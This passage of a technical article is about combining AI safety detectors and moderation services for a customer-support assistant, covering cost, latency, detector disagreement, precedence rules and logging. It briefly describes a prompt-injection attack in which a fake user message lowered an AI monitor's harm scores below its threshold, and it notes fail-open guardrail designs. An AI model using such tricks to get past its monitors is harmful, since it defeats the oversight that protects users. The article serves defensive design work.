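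Sample code also needs testing before anyone copies it. In *Guardrails*, OpenAI's sample homework filter trips when the message is not homework, the opposite of its stated purpose. Another sample treats a missing answer from the checking model as "not triggered", so it fails open.

### What a duplicated check costs

In December 2024, AWS cut the price of its content filters to $0.15 per 1,000 text units, or $150 per million (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%*, 2024). AWS's European site lists a higher price of about €0.259 per 1,000 units, or €259 per million (*Amazon Bedrock pricing*). If each message fits in one unit, a second hosted text check would cost the shop $150 a day at the dollar price. Checking replies as well would at least double that, and AWS's filter for forbidden topics would add the same amount again.

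Microsoft counts text in records of up to 1,000 characters, so a 7,500-character email thread counts as eight. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* explains that it bills for the records an application submits, so the customer pays twice when two parts of an application send the same text. Microsoft offers 5,000 text records a month free, which is enough for a small trial but would last the shop about seven minutes. The paid price depends on the customer's agreement with Microsoft.

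The calls cost little compared with the false alarms. In the worked example, the calls cost $150 a day and the new detector caught 120 extra harmful messages a day, which is $1.25 per extra message caught. It also blocked 19,780 more harmless messages a day. If one in ten of those blocks led to a support request that cost the shop $5 (again invented), the false alarms would cost about $9,900 a day, 66 times as much as the calls.

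Cloudflare's products make it easy to run the same check twice. Its firewall launched its unsafe-topic module with Llama Guard 3, and the AI Gateway guardrails also use Llama Guard 3, with the same 13 default categories. A company that turned on both would pay twice to check the same prompts with what may be the same model. The two should nearly always agree, so the second would catch almost nothing new. The gateway can also check replies, which the firewall does not. Customers can set each category separately for prompts and replies, so the company could set the gateway to ignore prompts and check only replies.

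The duplicate check would also add delay. Cloudflare says its gateway check typically adds about 500 milliseconds per request, close to what Zaratiana and colleagues measured for Qwen3Guard. It adds more for long texts, which the gateway splits into chunks.

A streaming guard checks a reply as the model writes it, making a decision at every token. *Predict, Don't React*, from April 2026, timed several at 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. At that speed, a 250-token reply would take 0.6 to 2.4 seconds of guard time, more than the half second that Cloudflare's check adds. A million such replies a day would keep about 7 to 28 copies of the guard busy if each copy made one decision at a time.

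Customers barely notice this work because it happens while the model is writing. In the study, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took about 10 milliseconds per token, and the slowest guard used 97% of that time, so it only just kept up. A 70-billion-parameter model took about 100 milliseconds per token, and no guard used more than a tenth of it. The guards in these tests counted a reply as unsafe only after two unsafe decisions in a row, so a customer could see at least one more token after the first unsafe decision.

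### One layer instead of separate services

eBay went the other way and replaced separate checks with a single layer. Sundar and Morabia (2026), in *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration for Multimodal Document Generation in Payments Dispute*, describe a system that writes summaries of the evidence when a customer disputes a payment. In the older design, a language model wrote a draft, one service looked for personal information and another moderated the content. If the draft failed a check, it went to staff or back to the model.

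One of the two drawbacks Sundar and Morabia give for this design is that delays and retries add up, because each service adds its own slow calls and each failure can start another round. If a draft has a 10% chance of failing each of three independent checks, it passes all three 73% of the time, so the model has to write 1.37 drafts on average. Running the checks in parallel shortens each round but doesn't reduce the number of rounds.

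The other drawback is that different teams enforce similar rules differently. For example, they may disagree slightly about what counts as a leak of personal information. Their checks then diverge, and engineers have to repeat every fix in several services. Cloudflare's design could avoid much of this without merging the detectors, because all the applications behind it can use the same detection results and the same kind of rules.

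eBay's new layer writes several drafts in parallel and scores each one against every rule. The score is

C = Σ w(j) · g(j) / Σ w(j),

where g(j) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the draft follows rule j, and w(j) is that rule's weight. The layer stops when a draft's score reaches a threshold, or when time runs out. Sundar and Morabia report that a typical run makes five attempts within a 20-second limit and reaches 91% compliance. Each draft has to go through the scoring, so extra drafts also mean extra checking.

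Averaging the rule scores is a risky way to enforce privacy. With ten equally weighted rules, a draft that prints the buyer's account number but follows the other nine perfectly would score 90%. A leak should disqualify a draft whatever its other scores. The timeout is also a weak point, because the layer in the published pseudocode fails open. When time runs out, it returns the best draft so far, even if its score is below the threshold. One of the paper's diagrams instead sends such drafts to human reviewers, which is the safer version to copy.

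The main measured gain is in disputes won. eBay won 45.7% of 659 disputes with the new summaries and 34.6% of 1,548 in the comparison group, a difference of 11 percentage points. Sundar and Morabia warn that the mix of cases may differ because they did not assign cases at random, and this seems to explain much of the gain. About three-quarters of the disputes with new summaries were fraud cases, compared with under half of the comparison group, and eBay wins fraud cases more often than cases about undelivered items. With the same mix, the comparison group would have won about 42.7%, which cuts the difference to roughly 3 points. The difference was 1.8 points for fraud cases, which could easily be chance, and 7.5 points for undelivered items (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 15.7).

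None of this measures what eBay gained by merging the checks. Sundar and Morabia argue that the new layer cuts delay, manual work and inconsistency, but they don't compare response times or report the cost per summary or how many human reviews it saved. They also didn't test the layer with parts removed, so the better results on undelivered items could come from writing several drafts rather than from using one set of rules. Running the old and new pipelines on the same disputes would show how much time the merger saved.

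## When a rule and a model disagree about the same message

eBay averages its scores, so nine good marks can outweigh one leaked account number. By contrast, *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a recipe from Temporal, which makes software for running multi-step programs, lets a fixed rule override the model. A language model reads a user's text, labels it safe, review or block, and gives its reasoning. Ordinary code then searches the text for contact information and banned keywords, and changes the label to "block" if it finds any.

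In the recipe's sample run, a user praises a product and invites readers to write to john.doe@example.com for a deal. The model labels the text safe because it is promotional but not harmful, but the rule blocks it. The record gives the rule's reason first, followed by the model's label and reasoning in brackets, so a reviewer can see that they disagreed.

### What the override secures, and what it loses

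An attacker can evade a fixed pattern by changing the spelling of a message, but not by making a persuasive argument. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) cites a research deployment that paused any tool call that a language-model monitor scored at 3 out of 10 or higher. When the researchers attacked their own system with a fake user message, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and 12 of 30 runs scored below the threshold. The fake message was part of the text that the monitor scored, so it could influence the result.

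If a rule's block always overrides the model's label, nothing can correct the rule's false alarms. Temporal's rule would block a customer's message that reads "Cancel order 123 and write to me at ana@example.com". The model would probably label the message safe, because a customer may give a shop her own address, but that label would not change the outcome.

Temporal's recipe calls the model even when the rule alone decides the outcome. Skipping the model whenever the rule fires would avoid those calls, but the log would then lose the model's disagreements, its only sign that a rule may have misfired. If the rule fires on 1% of the shop's million daily messages and a call costs a tenth of a cent (both figures are invented), these calls cost $10 a day.

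### How often detectors disagree

Even detectors of the same kind often disagree. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave four small commercial models the same safety policy and the same records of AI agents at work in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* Pairs of models reached the same verdict on 63% to 88% of the records. The team deliberately included more ambiguous cases than usual, so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer conflicts.

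Raw agreement is hard to interpret because two detectors that flag almost nothing will agree almost all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which two detectors agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one flags. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

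For example, *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) used Llama Guard 3 and another open guard model, WildGuard, to sort 200 replies into refusals and compliant answers. The two models agreed on 128 refusals and 58 compliant answers and disagreed on the other 14 replies, so p_o is 0.93. Each labelled 135 replies as refusals, so p_e is 0.675² + 0.325², or 0.56. Kappa is therefore 0.37 / 0.44 = 0.84.

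In *MUSE* (2026), WildGuard and a GPT-based judge agreed on 98.3% of 1,175 replies, but their kappa was only 0.65. Few of the replies were harmful, so chance alone would have produced about 95% agreement.

In the worked example, which uses invented figures, the shop's existing stack and its new detector agree on 97% of messages but have a kappa of 0.03. A low kappa isn't a fault in a detector meant to catch what the stack misses, but the shop still has to settle about 30,000 conflicts a day.

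A low kappa is more worrying between detectors that are supposed to do the same job. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard flagged similar shares of the same set of responses (14%, 17% and 20%), but their pairwise kappas were only 0.66, 0.48 and 0.47, so they often flagged different ones.

Agreement between judges also depends on the subject. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six language models whether replies were safe. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but handles more than two judges. Alpha was 0.60 on English replies about violence and similar harms. It was −0.04 on advice in regulated fields such as finance, although pairs of judges still gave the same answer 74% of the time. Adding more judges would not fix this,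 since they don't share a definition of "safe".

People also disagree about what is safe. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), two annotators who labelled Bengali replies as safe or unsafe had a kappa of 0.586, lower than the kappa between Llama Guard and WildGuard in the RAG test. It is probably unrealistic for a team to expect its detectors to agree more often than its own staff would.

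### Different questions, different thresholds, plain error

Two detectors can disagree because they are designed to detect different things, they use different thresholds, or one of them is wrong. Each cause needs its own remedy. For example, buying a better model will not fix a mismatch of thresholds.

Two detectors can disagree because they apply different criteria. The clearest example is in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), where a Qwen model and Llama Guard 3 judged the same 5,040 replies from six language models. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.417 on one model's replies, between 0.03 and 0.24 on four others, and −0.243 on the last. The Qwen judge had to decide whether a reply gave the harmful help requested, while Llama Guard had to decide whether it contained unsafe material. Llama Guard therefore flagged refusals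 such as "I can't help you make a firearm untraceable", which the Qwen judge correctly treated as refusals. The Qwen judge flagged general explanations of lock-picking that Llama Guard passed. The replies came from only 20 test items, so the exact kappas may not carry over to other data.

Hosted moderation services differ in the same way, although the evidence is thin. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial services, notes that researchers have paid little attention to any beyond Perspective and OpenAI's. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems on 1.3 million generated sentences. Mistral's moderation service scored friendly sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them at about 0.03. Mistral's service seems to react to the group named, and OpenAI's to what the sentence expresses about it.

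When a rule and a model disagree because they check for different harms, the remedy is to decide which detector has authority over each kind of harm. A "safe" result should not count if the detector doesn't cover the harm in question. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that ShieldGemma, whose policy covers four types of harm, missed most of the harms in BeaverTails, a broader dataset. Similarly, if a guard model has no fraud category, its "safe" label on a message is not evidence that the message is free of fraud.

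Two detectors that check for the same risk can still disagree because their thresholds differ. Weng and colleagues wrote strict and lenient versions of a policy covering the same risks. Switching from strict to lenient changed between 32% and 71% of a judge's verdicts, and all but one of the 398 changes went from unsafe to safe. In MUSE's multi-turn tests, WildGuard flagged 59% of replies. A second judge flagged 35% when it counted only full compliance with a harmful request, and 69% when it also counted partial compliance.

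Vendors' detectors score messages on different scales, so their cut-offs are not directly comparable. Judging by the verdicts that Fasching and Lelkes collected, OpenAI's service flags hate speech at a score of about 0.40 and Mistral's at 0.629. Mistral's service also gives higher scores, so its higher cut-off does not necessarily make it more lenient. Hateful sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.943 on Mistral's service and 0.417 on OpenAI's. A team that applied a cut-off of 0.6 to both would get two very different policies. It is better to start by setting each detector's threshold to give the same false positive rate on the team's own harmless traffic.

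Some disagreements are plain errors that differences in questions and thresholds don't explain. In Burnat and Davidson's test, Llama Guard called 45% of empty replies unsafe, apparently because it judged the user's request instead, and the researchers had to overwrite those verdicts. In an example from *Safety-Flag*, one model passed a sentence that called for barring disabled children from public schools but contained no slur, while two others flagged it.

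Some errors are close to random. When Weng and colleagues reran the same prompt at the setting meant to remove randomness, pairs of runs disagreed 0.7% to 6.8% of the time, depending on the judge. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front, without changing their meaning, flipped another 6% to 9% of verdicts for three of the four judges. A larger model, GPT-5.6, changed its verdicts no more often after rewording than on a plain rerun, but its reruns still disagreed 6.3% of the time.

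A team can usually tell the causes apart by reviewing a few hundred conflicts from its own log. If most of the conflicts fall in one category of harm, the detectors are probably answering different questions. If moving one cut-off removes most of them, the cause is the thresholds. If a rerun or a harmless rewording changes the verdict, the cause is detector error.

The first two problems can also come from the rules a company writes around a detector. The social network Bluesky applies fixed cut-offs to scores from the vendor Hive. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found harmful posts that scored just below a cut-off, and others that scored close to the maximum in categories for which Bluesky had no rule. Lowering the cut-off would catch the near misses, but Bluesky would have to write new rules to catch the others.

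### What blocking on any flag does to accuracy

The simplest way to resolve a disagreement is to apply the strictest verdict. Zaratiana and colleagues tested this inside GLiGuard, their small classifier, which predicts in one pass whether a prompt is safe, which harm categories it falls under and which jailbreak strategy it uses. They compared rules that each block a prompt if any prediction in a chosen set flags it. The table shows F1 on five benchmarks.

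| A prompt counts as unsafe if flagged by | OpenAI moderation set | Aegis 2.0 | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | WildGuard test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prediction only | 73.0 | 85.7 | 93.4 | 95.8 | 87.4 | 87.0 |
| Safety or harm category | 69.0 | 85.2 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| Safety or jailbreak strategy | 70.3 | 84.5 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 87.3 | 87.2 |
| Any of the three | 66.9 | 84.4 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 87.3 |

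The average hardly changes, but scores on individual benchmarks change more. "Any of the three" gains 5.3 points on SimpleSafetyTests and 3.5 on HarmBench, where most prompts are clearly harmful and there is little to flag wrongly. It loses 6.1 points on the OpenAI set, which has more borderline prompts. On replies, adding the harm-category prediction raises the HarmBench score by 2.1 points and lowers the other three by 0.4 to 0.9, leaving the average at 82.7.

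The OpenAI column is the most relevant to a shop whose traffic is 99.9% harmless, though even that set has a much larger share of harmful messages than a support queue does. An average that weights all five benchmarks equally makes the strictest rule appear to have almost no downside. Separate detectors might do better than GLiGuard's three predictions, which probably share many errors because they come from one network reading one text.

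### Precedence, weights, escalation and softer actions

Fixed precedence ranks the detectors in advance, as Temporal does. It can also be used to clear a message. When GLiGuard classifies a reply as a refusal, it sets the verdict to safe even if its safety prediction was "unsafe". That rule would have cleared the firearm refusal that Llama Guard flagged. It is riskier than Temporal's rule, because a harmful reply mistaken for a refusal gets through with no further check. A rule that can clear text therefore needs a much lower error rate than one that can only send text for review.

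Weighted scores let several weak signals add up. They work well for detectors that measure the same thing on the same scale, as Anthropic's probe and classifier do, but badly when one signal should be decisive. Zabolotnii describes a vendor's introductory example that quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. An 85% probability that a message requests login details adds only 0.38 to the sum, so that signal alone is not enough to quarantine the message.

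Zabolotnii also tested a weighted rule and a rule of mandatory checks on 174 constructed cases of a coding agent proposing to write a file. With the weights and threshold from a published example, the weighted rule allowed 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked. After tuning in hindsight, it matched the mandatory checks on every case. The proof shows that if each signal is a yes or a no, and each fires alone in some case, the two rules agree everywhere only when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. Any single signal is then enough to block, which makes the weighted rule the same as the any-flag rule. With a higher threshold, at least one detector can never block alone, and the team should make that choice knowingly.

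Scores from two detectors can also measure different things, even when they are on the same scale. To compare vendors, *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) spaced Azure's eight severity levels evenly between 0 and 1 and did the same with Lakera's five confidence levels. An Azure severity of 4 became 0.572 and Lakera's "likely" became 0.50.

Counting votes avoids the problem of differing scales, but the same vote threshold can become weaker evidence of harm when a team adds a detector. Suppose each check has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 2%, with independent errors, and the shop blocks when two checks flag. With two checks, two flags are 900 times as common among harmful messages as among harmless ones. With four checks, exactly two flags are only about 150 times as common, because each check that doesn't flag is evidence that the message is harmless. *Split the Labor* (2026) proves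 that, in general, a fixed vote count requires less and less evidence as the number of sources grows. The shop should therefore revisit every "two flags" rule when it adds the behavioural detector.

Escalation sends the conflict to a slower judge or a person. It is more useful when the rule and the model have different thresholds, because those messages are often borderline, than when they answer different questions, because the judge then only adds an answer to a third question. At two minutes each, human review of the shop's 30,000 daily conflicts would take 1,000 hours. Reviewers can also disagree with each other. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators chose between allowing, warning, reviewing and refusing, and they picked the same action for 85.5% of 27,819 items.

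The same data supports using softer actions. Where both annotators agreed, they chose "warn" or "review" for about 22% of items. A system that can only allow or block would have gone against their choice on all of those. The share would be smaller in live traffic, but such cases are probably concentrated among messages on which detectors disagree.

In Zabolotnii's second test, a model from another vendor wrote 124 new cases without seeing the rules. Both the mandatory checks and the tuned weighted rule allowed 35 of the 79 harmful cases. Changing the rule for combining verdicts doesn't help when none of the detectors checks for the problem.

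### A verdict table for the shop

The table gives separate outcomes for the text and for actions such as cancelling an order, because the behavioural detector evaluates the session and the other three evaluate the message. "Judge" means the slower language model from the worked example.

| Blocklist | Guard model | Moderation API | Behavioural detector | The message | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
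| – | – | – | – | answer | run |
| flag | – | – | – | mask the match, or ask the judge | wait for the judge |
| – | flag | – | – | ask the judge | wait for the judge |
| – | – | flag | – | ask the judge | wait for the judge |
| – | flag | flag | – | block and give the reason | none |
| – | – | – | flag | answer | hold, and ask the customer to verify |
| flag | – | – | flag | judge reads the whole session | hold |
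| – | flag | – | flag | block and give the reason | hold; staff review the session |
| flag | flag | flag | flag | block and give the reason | hold; staff review the account |

Under the table, the application doesn't block a message when only the behavioural detector fires. The sixth polite cancellation message contains nothing wrong, and in the worked example only 0.6% of the messages that only the new detector flagged were harmful. The cancellation itself might do damage, so the assistant keeps talking but holds the order. Asking "are you sure?" would not stop a thief who has taken over an account, but a code sent to the email address on file might. If the customer fails that test, staff also need to look at the five cancellations that have already gone through, because blocking the sixth message would not undo them.

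Once an honest clerk with twenty orders passes the test, the shop can exempt that account from that one signal for the rest of the day. The exemption shouldn't extend to the blocklist or the guard model, which detect other things.

When only the blocklist fires, the right action depends on the entry. Some patterns are wrong in any context, such as a known string of malicious code, and those should keep Temporal's override. Others are only suspicious. An email address in a support request should be masked, and the word "kill" in "kill my subscription" should go to the judge. GuardChain's patterns probably added most of that chain's errors on familiar prompts because they blocked without this second check. Splitting the list in two takes an afternoon and keeps the override for patterns that are always wrong.

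If the guard model and the moderation API both flag a message, the system blocks it without consulting the judge, although the two may make the same mistakes. The forensic firm that deals with forklift accidents would need a different row, which sends violence flags to the judge and blocks messages flagged in other categories.

The table should also list a detector that timed out, with the entry "no verdict" rather than a dash, because a dash counts as evidence that the message is harmless.

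### What to log, and how a customer appeals

Temporal's brackets preserve the losing verdict, but they put it inside a sentence, which is awkward to count. Separate fields work better. Zabolotnii's proposed record, written for agents in high-risk settings, covers most of what the shop needs, and adding the detectors' scores gives a list like this:

- identifiers for the message, session and account, and the time;
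- each detector's version, raw score, threshold, category and verdict, including "no verdict";
- the rule that settled the conflict, with its version;
- the action taken, and the reason the customer saw;
- a hash of the text (a short fingerprint that shows whether it has changed) and a pointer to the stored copy;
- whether the case needed a reviewer, who that was, and the outcome.

The hash proves which text the detectors checked, but a reviewer can't read the message from it, so an appeal also needs the original text. Blocked messages often contain the personal information the filter was meant to catch. The shop should keep them in separate storage that few people can access and delete them soon after the deadline for appeals.

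Versions matter because vendors change their models and sometimes withdraw them. The title of *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) refers to the withdrawal of one of the seven systems that Fasching and Lelkes compared. Without a recorded version, nobody can tell whether the rule that blocked a customer in March is the one in force today.

Telling the customer the reason settles many disputes without an appeal. In Temporal's sample run, the message "Please remove the email address and send your message again" would have solved the problem. For a behavioural flag, "we need to confirm it's you before cancelling more orders" is enough and doesn't reveal the threshold. Including a reference number lets support staff find the record.

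An appeal has to go to something other than the detector that blocked the message. Rerunning a blocklist gives the same answer, and rerunning a language-model judge may change the answer, but only by chance. A person should see the conversation, both verdicts and the rule that chose between them. Two annotators often disagree, so it is worth having a second person review the case before the shop closes an account.

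Zabolotnii adds two conditions for human review. If no qualified reviewer is available in time, the system keeps the action on hold or stops it, and never approves it by default. An approval also lapses if the input, the rules or the component changes before the action runs. For example, approval to cancel order 126 should not cover a request that now names order 127.

The overruled verdicts in the log give a better estimate of false alarms than appeals do. Each week, the shop can have someone read 100 messages that the blocklist blocked and the model called safe. If 90 turn out to be harmless, the share among all such messages is probably between 83% and 94%, and the entries responsible should move from the list that blocks messages to the list that sends them to the judge. A similar sample of messages that the model flagged and a higher-ranked rule cleared shows whether ranking that rule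 above the model lets harmful messages through.
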